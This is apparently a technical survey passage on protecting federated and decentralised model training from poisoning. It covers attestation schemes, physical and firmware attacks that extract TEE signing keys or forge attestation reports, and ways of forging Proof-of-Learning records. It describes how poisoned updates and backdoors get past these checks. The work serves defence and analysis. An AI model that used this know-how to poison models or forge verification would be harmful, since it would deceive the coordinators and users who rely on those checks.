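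2. The Secure World verifies the signature and confirms that the counter is higher than the last one. The counter does the job of the random challenge.
3. The Secure World switches off interrupts, so that no other software can cut in, and hashes the entire Non-Secure program memory $P$ together with the request: $h = H(P, f, I, c)$.
4. The function runs in the Non-Secure World. Before using the stored data, it calls the Secure World, which hashes the data and compares the result with the hash saved after the last approved run. When the function has finished changing the data, it calls the Secure World again to save the new hash.
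5. If the stored data failed the comparison, the run ends without a proof. Otherwise the Secure World signs the output $O$: $\sigma = \operatorname{Sign}_{sk}(H(h, O))$.
6. The coordinator, which has its own copy of the approved program memory, verifies the signature. It must also have inspected the function to make sure that it makes both calls and never turns interrupts back on.

For federated learning, the chain begins with a proof that the dataset is empty. Each sensor reading then gets its own proof, and so does the training run at the end. The coordinator receives the trained weights and the signatures but never the readings.

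Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes built an electricity meter around a development board with 256 KB of working memory. It stored five days of hourly readings and trained a network with a single layer of eight neurons to predict the next hour's demand. Recording a reading took about 0.7 seconds and training took about 3.8. In a test with more data, where local training took about 23 seconds, SLAPP added roughly 0.6 seconds, or 2.6%. A server could check the proofs from 500 contributors and combine their models in less than a second. But the overhead depends on the type of signature, and a version designed to resist quantum computers took about 20 seconds per proof.

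The researchers also simulated two attackers, and SLAPP caught both. One altered the stored readings before training, and the other altered the trained weights before they reached the coordinator. The researchers claim that SLAPP distinguishes poisoned from authentic data without error, no matter how varied the honest data is or how many devices the attacker controls. They deduce this from the design, and the two simulations add little evidence for it. They compared SLAPP with robust aggregation on features and running time, but did not measure how accurate a model stays under attack with each.

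The claim also does not cover physical attacks on the device or manipulation of the surroundings that the sensor measures. They assume that TrustZone works as intended and that the approved function contains no exploitable bug. They suggest adding a robust aggregation rule where physical attacks are a concern.

SLAPP would be hard to move to a general-purpose computer. A meter runs one fixed program, so the coordinator knows what its memory should contain, but a laptop has no single correct hash because its owner can install other software. Switching off interrupts is also awkward, since a device that trains for 23 seconds can't respond to anything else in that time. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes propose locking the relevant memory instead.

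### Sentinel: recording how the code ran

An attacker can exploit a bug in genuine code to make the program jump to the wrong instructions, or to overwrite a gradient just after the program has calculated it. The code itself is unchanged, so its hash remains correct. SLAPP rules out such attacks by assuming bug-free functions. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes Sentinel, a scheme intended to detect them. It is unrelated to Pluralis's SENTINEL, which checks the values passed between pipeline stages.

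They add recording instructions to the training program. While it runs, a recorder inside a TEE logs the control flow, which is the sequence of jumps, calls and returns that the program makes. It also logs the use of critical variables. The learning rate, batch size and loaded dataset become read-only before training starts. Weights, gradients and the loss have to change, so the recorder tracks how they change. For example, the weights may change only in the step that applies the gradients. At the end of the round, the device signs

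$$\sigma = \operatorname{Sign}_{sk}\big(H(R_{\text{flow}},\, R_{\text{var}},\, \Delta,\, c)\big)$$

where $R_{\text{flow}}$ and $R_{\text{var}}$ are the two records, $\Delta$ is the update and $c$ is the coordinator's challenge for that round. The coordinator compares the records with the path that correct training should take and rejects the update at the first mismatch. A complete record is practical because training repeats the same few operations in a predictable order.

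Zhang and colleagues tested the scheme with 100 contributors on two image datasets. The attacker either diverted the program to a malicious training step or replaced the honest update with a false one. The percentages below show how often a backdoor worked on CIFAR-10 when each contributor had pictures from only half the categories.

| Defence | Program diverted | Update replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 38.5% | 67.8% |
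| Krum | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Median | 59.5% | 93.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 44.0% | 69.0% |
| Bulyan | 76.0% | 95.0% |
| FLTrust | 28.3% | 26.5% |
| Sentinel | 0% | 0% |

The attacks were variants of ones designed to defeat Krum, which helps explain why Krum did so badly. FLTrust came closest to Sentinel. It held the second attack to 0.1% on pictures of clothing when the data was evenly divided.

Sentinel's zeros follow from its design, because every attacker in these tests broke a rule that the recorder enforces. No attacker fed mislabelled pictures to an unmodified program. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the 100 contributors were hostile, which makes the other rows hard to judge.

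They claim that Sentinel is the most accurate method against attacks meant to ruin the whole model, but their figures do not always support this. In one CIFAR-10 test, median aggregation reached 69.0% and Sentinel 67.4%. They also report 88.5% for Krum in that test, almost 20 points above every other method, which is probably an error.

The researchers measured the overhead of attestation on Raspberry Pi boards, which are cheap single-board computers. Attestation lengthened training by about 9% to 20% and raised memory use by less than 1%. The largest record was 119 KB, and the coordinator needed at most about 6 milliseconds to check a record. Record size grew roughly in proportion to the number of training examples, so longer training would produce much larger records.

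Zhang and colleagues exclude direct defence against physical attacks, such as interference with sensors or induced hardware faults. They also trust the privileged software that controls access to memory. That is reasonable in their setting, where an army owns the drones and sensors and the enemy breaks in remotely. But in an open network, the contributor may be the attacker and can replace the operating system. SLAPP requires less trust in the contributor's software, because it assumes the attacker can control everything in the Non-Secure World.

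### VerifiableFL: a signed record of every step

Attestation usually takes place when a program starts, so a contributor could pass the check and then skip a data-cleaning step in a later round without changing the evidence. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, 2024) has the hardware sign a record of each step, so that an auditor can later test claims about the finished model. It is meant for organisations that train together on their own data and do not fully trust one another or the coordinator.

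A typical round has four kinds of step: a contributor trains the model, adds noise to the result for privacy, and sends it to the coordinator, which combines the updates and then produces the next shared model. The record of a step contains hashes of its inputs, its code and its outputs. The auditor links step $x$ to step $y$ if they have a hash in common:

$$\text{out}(x) \cap \text{in}(y) \neq \varnothing$$

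The links form a graph of the entire training run. The auditor confirms each signature with the hardware manufacturer, compares the code hashes with an approved list, and checks that the graph has the expected shape. Different kinds of cheating leave different marks:

| Deviation | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| A participant changes the training or averaging code | A code hash that is not on the approved list |
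| Someone alters an update in transit | An input hash that matches no earlier output |
| A contributor skips the noise step, or the coordinator drops a contributor | Missing steps or links in the graph |
| A contributor changes its dataset between rounds | A new dataset hash |
| A contributor trains on data that it has not cleaned | A dataset hash that the cleaning program never produced |

Each participant also signs its own records, so the auditor knows whom to blame. None of these checks requires access to the data.

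Guo and colleagues were also concerned that TEEs leak secrets, which researchers have repeatedly extracted through side channels such as patterns in encrypted memory. If the software inside a TEE held the key to a secure connection with the coordinator, a contributor who obtained that key could send false updates over the trusted connection. VerifiableFL therefore runs its steps in "exclaves", which protect code and data from alteration but hold no secret keys. The signing key stays in a separate security processor. This design loses little, since the contributor already owns the data being processed.

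Exclaves need a small change to the firmware of AMD's security processor, but AMD does not let outsiders load modified firmware. Guo and colleagues therefore emulated that part of the system in software, so they have not yet shown that the system resists leaks on real hardware.

The VerifiableFL experiments measured speed. With four contributors and models of up to 137 million weights, the system was less than 10% slower than unprotected training for five of six models. It was 29% slower for the smallest model, which trains quickly, so fixed overhead takes up a larger share of its running time. Signing a record took about 3 milliseconds, and hashing a gigabyte of data took about 0.7 seconds. The paper explains how an auditor would detect each deviation, but it doesn't test the system against staged attacks or compare it with robust aggregation. VerifiableFL can be combined with robust aggregation,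 because the coordinator could run a median inside an exclave and prove that it had done so.

A contributor can still cheat even if all the records are correct. A record proves only that at least one run of the approved code turned the recorded inputs into the recorded output. If training involves random choices, a contributor could run it many times and submit the result that best suits the attack. To keep bad updates out of the model, the coordinator also has to check each round's records before averaging, rather than waiting until training has ended.

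In the threat model, a dishonest participant controls the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines). The model excludes physical tampering with the hardware.

### Honest code and honest data

A contributor can obtain a valid proof from any of these three systems and still poison the model. The phone owner who types a false sentence several thousand times would pass every check, and the content farms that worried Google would carry out the same attack on a larger scale. In Google's design, apps also store the training examples on the phone, and Bonawitz and colleagues warn that malware may be able to reach stored data. Malware that rewrote the examples would not change the app's code.

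VerifiableFL also can't detect data that was poisoned before it was registered. A hospital could reverse the labels on its records before training starts and register the result as its dataset. The hash would then stay the same in every round, and the dataset would pass the audit. A compulsory cleaning step removes only what the cleaning program can detect. Guo and colleagues tried a small model that removes abusive text, which took 257 seconds per contributor and added 2% to the training time. It would probably miss a false medical claim in polite language, because it is designed to detect abuse.

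SLAPP narrows the gap by requiring data to come from the device's own sensor, but an attacker can respond by staging what the sensor measures. The owner of an electricity meter could run heaters at three o'clock every morning, and the meter would accurately record a pattern of demand created only to mislead the model. A camera can likewise take an authentic picture of a printed photograph. Staging a scene takes more effort than editing a file, especially for a thousand devices at once, so the restriction still has some value. It is harder to apply to labels such as the diagnosis in a patient's record, which a person types in and no sensor can confirm.

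Even so, attested code limits what an attacker can do. He can't multiply his update by 100 or calculate one designed to evade Krum, so he has to rely on bad data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that attacks using only bad data require many more attackers than attacks that manipulate the update directly.

The approved program can also enforce limits that the coordinator cannot, such as the limit on each contributor's data that Shejwalkar and colleagues recommended. Attestation would expose a contributor who removed the limit. The program could also cap the size of its update before secure aggregation hides it, so the coordinator would know the update was within the cap without seeing it. SLAPP can prove the execution of any function the coordinator names, so that function could include both limits. This combination may be the best reason to use attestation on private data, but none of the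 three papers tested it.

Attestation can also cover the training data when the coordinator assigns public text, because the coordinator can compute the correct dataset hash and put it on the approved list beside the hash of the code. A record like VerifiableFL's would then prove that the approved program trained on the assigned text. A contributor could no longer introduce poison through private data, but the public text might still contain poison that strangers had planted earlier.

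### Flawed code, many devices and missing hardware

An approved list identifies code but does not guarantee its quality. If the approved version contains an exploitable bug, every device running it will pass until the coordinator removes it from the list. Removing it then shuts out honest owners who have not updated. Sentinel may detect an exploit that diverts the program from its normal path. It would not detect a design mistake, such as accepting training examples from any app on the phone, because the program would still be following the expected path.

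Attestation also doesn't limit how many devices one person owns. If the check works, an attacker can't use emulated phones and has to buy real ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimated a price of $25 per phone, so 200 phones would cost $5,000. If the network accepted one identity per phone, all 200 would pass as separate contributors.

Many would-be contributors lack suitable hardware. SLAPP needs a processor with TrustZone-M and a signing key that the manufacturer or operator has installed safely. Guo and colleagues tested VerifiableFL on AMD server processors, adding Nvidia H100 data-centre processors for two of the six models. Most of the machines in Agora's public run had consumer graphics cards. A coordinator could refuse every device that cannot attest, but then only people who own certain manufacturers' products could join. If it exempted devices that cannot attest, an attacker could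 claim to have one.

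## Does attestation hold when the attacker owns the machine?

SLAPP, Sentinel and VerifiableFL do not account for physical attacks on the hardware, and neither do AMD and Intel for their server processors' trusted execution environments (TEEs). AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) responds to an attack on the wiring between processor and memory. AMD plans no fix because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP, its TEE for virtual machines. Intel's notice on the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), takes the same position for its two server TEEs, SGX, which protects part of a program, and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine.

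This suits a bank that rents a server in a guarded data centre. The bank wants protection from the provider's software and relies on the guards to keep strangers away from the memory modules. In an open network, the coordinator distrusts the contributor, who usually keeps the machine at home or in a private server room and can open the case. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) points out this mismatch in permissionless blockchain networks, which admit a machine located anywhere if it presents a valid attestation.

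### Five attacks on server processors

Researchers published five relevant attacks between September 2025 and September 2026. The costs below leave out the server itself.

| Attack | Processors | Access needed | Cost | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | Intel Xeon, 3rd generation | Device fitted to the memory | Under $1,000 | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel Xeon, 4th and 5th generation, and Xeon 6; AMD EPYC with Zen 5 cores | Device fitted to the memory | Under $1,000 | Out of scope |
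| Fabricked (April 2026) | AMD EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 | Administrator's control of the software | No special hardware | Firmware update |
| BadFuse (May 2026) | AMD EPYC 7003 ("Milan") | Control of the software and firmware | No special hardware | No action |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory | Device fitted to the memory | $159 | Told before publication |

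WireTap, from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and lets the attacker watch the traffic. The traffic is encrypted, but in current server TEEs the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value, so the attacker can work out secrets from the repeats. Intel's older SGX for desktop processors did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory, compared with up to a terabyte for the server version.

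*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* is an essay by an employee of Ritual, a company building a blockchain network that uses TEEs. It reports that the WireTap team took under 45 minutes to extract a key that could sign false SGX reports, which Intel's own verification software accepted. The team then used a forged report to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that runs programs on encrypted data. The network sent the false node its consensus seed, a secret meant only for genuine TEEs. The team advised such networks to require some further permission before a party can become a trusted node.

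TEE.fail extended the attack to DDR5, the current type of server memory, and to TDX. Earlier researchers had put the price of the equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They extracted a signing key from a fully updated Intel machine, whose security status was "UpToDate", the highest level. They also passed off an attestation from an NVIDIA graphics processor in another computer as their own, then ran graphics workloads without TEE protection. On AMD, they recovered a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine, but not the key that signs AMD's attestation reports. Intel told them that no microcode update could change how its processors encrypt memory, so current machines will stay vulnerable.

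*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that hostile software, without an interposer, can misdirect traffic between parts of an AMD processor, making its security processor start the system incorrectly. The attacker can then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. AMD could not call this out of scope, because SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand a hostile administrator. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists firmware updates for the four main server series. AMD released these updates in November and December 2025, months before it published the flaw. The bulletin mentions only a risk to integrity, but Schlüter and colleagues also demonstrated a loss of confidentiality.

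An attestation report includes the firmware version, so a coordinator can refuse machines without the Fabricked update. BadFuse defeats this check on Milan, the oldest of the four series. AMD gives each firmware version its own signing key, which comes from a chain of secrets. In simplified form, the secret for version $v-1$ is a hash of the secret for version $v$:

$$s_{v-1} = H(s_v)$$

Firmware at version 5 can hash its own secret to calculate the secrets for version 4 and below, but it cannot calculate the one for version 6 because nobody can run the hash backwards. An attacker who breaks into old firmware should therefore be unable to sign as if the machine were up to date. The chain of secrets starts from a root seed stored in the chip, which only the permanent start-up code should be able to read.

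Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, put vulnerable early firmware on a Milan server, ran their own code on its security processor and extracted the root seed. Anyone who has the seed can derive the key for any firmware version, so a Milan machine can present a valid report for firmware it is not running, including firmware with the Fabricked update.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) deals with the first step of this attack, the break-in through old firmware, and calls it a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021. When Shen and Qin reported the second step, AMD replied that its expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary on this ticket", because the second step depends on the first. This isn't a good answer, because a server's owner can reinstall the old firmware, and the chain of keys exists to expose an owner who does so. Shen and Qin have published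 working code, so a later attacker doesn't have to repeat their research.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) is also a physical attack, but it interferes with memory as well as observing it. It uses an interposer that drops chosen writes to memory, so the processor reads old contents as though they were new. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the old contents still decrypt correctly. On Intel TDX, the attacker can start a virtual machine with any software and replace the record of what it loaded with the record of a trusted program. The processor then signs a valid report containing the false record. De Meulemeester and colleagues also interfered with protected virtual machines on AMD, but they describe forged reports only for Intel.

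The $159 covers parts, but not labour, for one device in a batch of ten. Fitting the device takes minutes, and the rest of the attack runs in software. The device works at the memory's full speed, while earlier DDR5 interposers slowed the machine down and so were easier to notice. This difference matters in a data centre but not at home, where there is nobody to notice a slowdown.

All five attacks target server processors. None breaks Android's attestation or TrustZone-M, which SLAPP depends on, but this does not show that either would withstand a determined owner, and SLAPP does not claim that it would withstand one itself.

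### What one signing key can do

Under working attestation, a dishonest contributor has to run the approved program and can only feed it bad data. An attacker who has extracted the signing key $sk$ can skip the program and calculate

$$\sigma = \operatorname{Sign}_{sk}\big(H(\text{code}),\, \Delta_{\text{attacker}},\, c\big)$$

Here $H(\text{code})$ is the public hash of the approved program, $\Delta_{\text{attacker}}$ is any update the attacker chooses, and $c$ is the coordinator's latest challenge. The coordinator finds a valid signature and an approved hash, so it accepts the update even though the approved program never ran.

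An extracted attestation key is worse than one dishonest machine in the network, because its holder can copy it, sell it or use it on a computer with no TEE. DDRop, by contrast, requires a particular server with the interposer in it. Chuang and colleagues could sign forged reports on any processor. One of their forged TDX reports passed at the highest trust level despite containing nonsensical measurements, according to the essay from Ritual. A coordinator would have rejected that report for its unknown hash, but the forger could just as easily have put in the approved one.

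A stolen key would also defeat the more elaborate training records. Its holder could forge a complete set of records for training that never took place, and VerifiableFL's auditor would accept them.

The damage is greatest where the coordinator relies on the contributor's software to limit updates. Suppose the approved program caps the size of each update before secure aggregation hides it. An attacker with a forged signature can ignore the cap and carry out model replacement in a single round, and the coordinator can't see the oversized update.

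VerifiableFL ran on AMD server processors, and the five attacks affect it to different degrees. Its protected areas hold no secret keys, so the technique that Chuang and colleagues used on AMD would extract none from them. BadFuse takes the root seed from the security processor, where VerifiableFL keeps its signing key. Guo and colleagues also assume a participant who controls the operating system and the hypervisor, which is the access that Fabricked uses. A deployment on newer, updated AMD processors would avoid both software attacks, BadFuse and Fabricked, but would still depend on participants not tampering with their memory modules.

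The number of false contributors one key can support depends on how the coordinator counts them. The manufacturer's certificate ties each key to the identifier of one processor, so all the forged reports would appear to come from the same chip. A coordinator that allows one identity per chip would admit one false contributor, while one that counts virtual machines might admit dozens, because a single server can legitimately run that many. To get a second chip's key, the attacker needs another server and, for TEE.fail, about 15 minutes, since the same interposer should work again.

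The attacks can also hurt honest contributors. Takagi and Hasegawa's server proves to contributors that it combines their updates inside a TEE, but its operator owns the machine. With an extracted key, the operator could present the same proof while reading individual updates, or claim to combine them by median while using a plain mean.

None of the five teams attacked a training network, and there is no known case of anyone poisoning a federated model with a forged attestation. The nearest precedent is WireTap's entry to Secret Network's test network, which showed that a working open network would admit a stranger on forged evidence. An attacker who got into a training network this way would only have to send a bad update.

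### Redirected connections

A contributor can also misuse a genuine report from another machine. Many systems use attested TLS, which sends attestation evidence over an encrypted connection so that the checking party knows its messages end up inside an approved TEE. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) discusses two weaknesses that Muhammad Usama Sardar and colleagues described in 2026.

In a diversion attack, an attacker silently redirects a connection meant for one machine to another running identical approved software. In a relay attack, the attacker connects to a genuine TEE, obtains its evidence and presents it to the checking party over a separate connection. The checking party believes it is talking to the TEE, but the attacker sits between them and can read the traffic on both sides. The relay attack is listed in the public register of software flaws as high severity.

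For a training network, the relay attack is the more serious of the two. A contributor with no TEE could present an honest machine's evidence as its own and send a false update over the connection. This requires no stolen key if the evidence covers only a random challenge. It is much harder if the evidence also covers the connection's certificate, because the attacker then needs a private key from inside the TEE. A signature over the update itself, as in SLAPP, gives further protection because the attacker can pass on the TEE's signed update but can't change it.

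Diversion does little for a poisoner if the other machine really runs the approved software, but it becomes useful when the connection ends at a machine whose owner has an interposer. Sakurai argues that proof of who manages a machine would therefore deal with both attacks. The argument depends on attestation revealing any known flaw in the processor's firmware. BadFuse is an exception, because the owner of a Milan machine can choose which firmware version it reports.

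### Are the attacks outside the promise?

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from the company Confidential.ai, argues that the physical attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to leave such attacks out of the threat model. That model assumes that the host's software may be malicious, but that whoever has the hardware won't tamper with it. In a commercial cloud, one company usually controls both, so the customer has to trust it not to tamper with the hardware while distrusting the software it runs.

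This is an accurate account of what AMD promised, and nobody who rents a well-guarded server has been misled. But the promise doesn't help an open network, where contributors have physical control of the hardware. The coordinator would have to trust a contributor before it could learn anything about them from attestation.

The argument also covers only the three attacks that use an interposer. Fabricked and BadFuse fall within the threat model SEV-SNP was designed for. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have extracted the root seed from first-generation parts, and they treat flaws in AMD's firmware as a separate risk that the user has to accept. The set of attacks AMD defends against can also change. After BadRAM, an earlier attack that made one memory location appear at two addresses, AMD added a start-up check for such duplicates and now includes the result in the attestation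 report.

### Revoking stolen keys

A manufacturer can withdraw its certificate for a leaked key, and coordinators can then refuse reports signed with that key. But someone must first discover the leak. Forged reports carry correct signatures, and an attacker who extracted the key at home has no reason to disclose it. A coordinator might become suspicious if one chip appeared to run in two places at once, but a careful attacker can avoid that. Sakurai notes that even after the manufacturer is told about the leak, revocation may take time.

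A new key doesn't help much when the suspected attacker owns the machine. A factory reset gives an Intel machine a new identity, but its owner can attack that one with the same interposer. On AMD's Milan chips (the EPYC 7003 series), every signing key comes from the same root seed in the chip, so a coordinator would have to permanently refuse any chip whose seed had been extracted. Since it can't tell which owners have done this, it might refuse the whole series. Losing one ageing series would be tolerable, but TEE.fail affects nearly all the server TEEs on the market, so refusing every model open to a physical attack would exclude too many machines.

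Revocation also comes too late for updates that the coordinator has already averaged into the model.

### Proof of Cloud and TEE Anchor

Ordinary attestation doesn't show where a machine is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that Google publishes the start-up firmware for its protected virtual machines, and that anyone can run it on an Intel server in a basement. The resulting report looks exactly like one from Google's data centre, and producing it doesn't require a stolen key.

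*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing evidence with a second security component, the trusted platform module (TPM). The cloud provider issues the TPM's certificate, and the design ties the TPM's signed evidence to the TEE's report so the two can't come from different machines. Rezabek and colleagues treat the provider as a neutral third party because they assume it would lose more in reputation by attacking its own servers than it could gain. They built the system on Intel TDX servers in Google's cloud. Sakurai objects that TPMs have flaws of their own and that their signatures take 300 to 550 milliseconds.

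The Proof of Cloud Alliance is a separate project with a similar name. It keeps a shared register of which processors are in which facilities, and its members admit new entries by majority vote. It has published plans for three levels of checking, but according to the essay from Ritual, only the lowest is in operation. At that level, people visit a provider to verify that it has a particular machine. This evidence doesn't depend on the provider's word, but someone has to inspect every processor, so the method would be hard to use with thousands of contributors. The second level would use the design by Rezabek and colleagues.

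TEE Anchor needs neither visits nor a TPM. An organisation that manages a set of servers reads each processor's unique identifier from manufacturer-signed data and issues its own certificate for that identifier. A coordinator carries out ordinary attestation, then checks that the identifier in the attestation evidence matches one in the organisation's certificates. An attacker who steals the key from a server at home fails this second check, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that server's identifier, which the organisation has not certified. The organisation can revoke a machine's certificate when it sells the machine or finds that someone has compromised it, without waiting for Intel or AMD.

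In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel systems and stayed below 10 on the others. The tests measured speed and did not include an attack. Intel offers a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its own processors only. AMD has one intended for cloud providers.

Either approach would stop a contributor who uses an interposer at home. An insider is harder to stop. De Meulemeester and colleagues say a device could get into a data centre through a rogue technician, tampering during delivery or compulsion by the authorities, and DDRop needs only one short visit. Sakurai relies on the organisation's physical security to prevent such access.

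Guards also don't protect against attacks that run in software. If a provider rented out whole Milan servers and let customers change the firmware, a customer could in principle extract the root seed remotely from a machine with a valid endorsement. Someone could also extract the seed and then sell the server to a trusted organisation. Sakurai suggests resetting a machine's identity when it arrives, which Intel's processors allow, and lists resettable identifiers as future work. On Milan, a reset would have to replace a seed that is part of the chip.

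### Who can still join

These schemes restore the value of attestation by shifting trust to the organisation that has the machine, so a coordinator has to decide which organisations it trusts. According to the essay from Ritual, every blockchain network that published a response to WireTap and TEE.fail either already had admission controls beyond attestation or added them afterwards. Secret Network now admits machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud without individual approval, while other machines need a place on a whitelist or a vote. One reader replied that a network needs some kind of filter in any case, because without one it has no protection against Sybil attacks.

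Some training networks would lose more openness than others. Most contributors to Agora's public run used consumer graphics cards, and no data centre will vouch for a home computer. Covenant-72B's contributors already needed data-centre hardware, so more of them might be able to get an endorsement. But if everyone had to rent a machine from an approved cloud provider, the network would be pooling money to buy computing power that the cloud companies already own.

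A hospital could issue TEE Anchor certificates for its own servers, but a coordinator that suspects the hospital couldn't rely on them. To get an independent endorsement, the hospital would probably have to train on servers in someone else's building. Its patient records would then leave the premises, even if they stayed encrypted outside the TEE, and federated learning was supposed to make that unnecessary.

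## Does verified computation keep poison out?

A coordinator that can't trust the hardware in a stranger's home can check the stranger's work instead. If a checker repeats part of the training and gets the same result, it doesn't matter who owns the machine or what software it ran. The term "verified compute" covers both this check and a weaker one, which establishes only that a contributor has the hardware it claims.

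### Checking the hardware

One slow machine can hold up a whole training round, so there are practical reasons to collect information about contributors' hardware, but that information is hard to verify. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which the company Prime Intellect trained a reasoning model of 32 billion weights with help from unvetted contributors. Each contributor installed a program that detected the machine's graphics processor, memory and storage, tested its connection and uploaded the results to a directory. Because the program ran on the contributor's own machine, the contributor could have modified it to report a different processor.

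A timed test is harder to fake. The coordinator could set a calculation that only the claimed processor can finish in time. But a contributor could rent that processor for an hour, or use one machine to answer for ten accounts. Testing all accounts at once, repeatedly and without warning, would make both tricks more expensive.

False hardware claims help a poisoner mainly by making identities cheaper. Contributors to Covenant-72B were each expected to have at least eight data-centre processors, which makes an identity expensive only if they can't join without that hardware. A contributor who does own eight processors can still send a poisoned update, and no hardware test would reveal it.

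### Repeating a random sample

To make training checkable, a contributor saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at regular intervals, and sends the coordinator a hash of each. The hashes commit the contributor to those checkpoints, because any later change to a checkpoint would change its hash. The checker picks some steps at random only after the hashes are sent, because a contributor who knew the choice in advance could behave honestly on just those steps. For each chosen step, the checker asks for the checkpoint before it, repeats the step with the same data and settings, and compares the result with the checkpoint after it.

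Suppose the checker repeats each step with probability $v$, and repeating a tampered step reveals the tampering with probability $d$. A contributor who tampers with $b$ steps escapes with probability

$$(1-vd)^b$$

| Tampered steps | 10% checked, all tampering detected | 10% checked, 90% of tampering detected | 50% checked, all tampering detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 91% | 50% |
| 5 | 59% | 62% | 3% |
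| 10 | 35% | 39% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 12% | 15% | 0.0001% |

These odds work well against a contributor who skips training to save money, because skipping one step saves almost nothing. But sabotage may take only one step. A single attacker planted a backdoor in one round in the model-replacement experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues. Checking a 10% sample of the training would miss that round nine times out of ten. To catch it 95% of the time, the checker would have to repeat 95% of the training, which defeats the purpose of handing the work to others.

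A cap on update size makes sampling more useful because the attacker has to spread the change over many rounds. In the earlier example, an attacker capped at 0.1 needed 30 rounds to move a weight from 0.50 to 0.53. With a 10% chance of a check in each round, the attacker would avoid being checked in all 30 about 4% of the time. The gradual backdoor that Ersoy and colleagues added a tenth at a time would avoid a check about 35% of the time if it took ten steps.

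If the checker finishes after the coordinator averages the update, the coordinator may have to return to an older version of the model and discard everyone's work since then. Each Covenant-72B update combined 30 local steps, so a checker with only the finished update would have to repeat all 30. To check just one step, it would need the intermediate versions of the model, and each copy of the 72 billion weights takes up 288 GB at 32-bit precision.

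Honest machines also get slightly different results from the same computation. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. On a calculator that keeps three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 if you add from left to right, but 1,010 if you add the two 4s first. Graphics processors split long sums between thousands of small units, and different processor models split them differently. A checker therefore has to either tolerate small differences or eliminate them.

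### Proof-of-Learning and the attacks on it

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, chose tolerance. They wanted a record of training that could settle who owned a disputed model, or confirm that untrusted machines had done their share of a distributed training job. The trainer logs the weights every $k$ steps, along with the examples used and the settings. The checker starts from the logged weights $W_t$, repeats $k$ steps to reach $W'_{t+k}$, and accepts the record if

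$$\lVert W_{t+k} - W'_{t+k} \rVert < \delta$$

The tolerance $\delta$ must be larger than the differences between honest machines but much smaller than the distance between two separately trained models. To save work, the checker repeats only the few largest updates in each pass through the data. Jia and colleagues expected large jumps to reveal a forged record, and argued that forging a convincing one would take at least as much work as training.

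Later work contradicted that claim. Zhang and colleagues published forgeries that took less computation, but these worked only when the forger could choose a long interval between checkpoints. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) then presented attacks without that restriction. Congyu Fang, who is not the Fang behind the attack on Krum, worked on them with all seven inventors of Proof-of-Learning.

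One attack exploits the tolerance $\delta$. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.001 and a forger wants to explain how a weight went from 0.50 to 0.53. The forger invents 99 checkpoints in between, each 0.0003 from the last, and declares a learning rate of almost zero. When the checker repeats a step, the weight barely moves, so the result is only 0.0003 from the logged value and the checker accepts it. In tests on two image classifiers, these forged records passed even when the checker repeated every step. Inventing a checkpoint took less computation than running the model once.

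The other attack exploits how the checker chooses which steps to repeat. If the checker repeats the five largest updates in each pass, the forger computes five genuine updates with a high learning rate, so that they are large, and invents the rest. The checker picked the genuine updates every time. Checking a random sample of steps avoids this weakness.

The forger in these attacks wants credit for a stolen model, but the final weights could equally be those of a backdoored model. A training network can prescribe the learning rate, which blocks the attack that relies on a tiny learning rate. But it still has to allow for differences between machines, so a contributor could train honestly and add a change just smaller than the tolerance $\delta$ at every step. The detection probability $d$ is zero for those steps, so checking more of them doesn't help.

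Fang and colleagues suggest a tolerance that shrinks with the update. If $g$ is the logged update and $g'$ the repeated one, the checker accepts only if

$$\lVert g - g' \rVert < \min(\lVert g \rVert, \lVert g' \rVert)$$

This stopped every attack known at the time, because an update that barely moves the weights now gets almost no tolerance. But the rule is a loose defense against poisoning, since an update can differ from the honest one by nearly its own length, point almost 60 degrees away from it, and still pass. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove such a check secure without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

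### Verde: making honest machines agree

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) eliminates the differences instead. The team, mostly from Gensyn, wrote a library called RepOps that performs the additions in a fixed order on every machine. Honest results then match exactly, so the checker needs no tolerance and any mismatch means that somebody made a mistake or cheated.

Fixing the order of operations leaves parts of the processor idle. Training a Llama model with a billion weights took 67% longer on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, and 374% longer on a smaller T4. RepOps supported only 32-bit arithmetic. It guaranteed matching results only for programs running on one graphics processor, whereas Covenant-72B's contributors each used at least eight at once.

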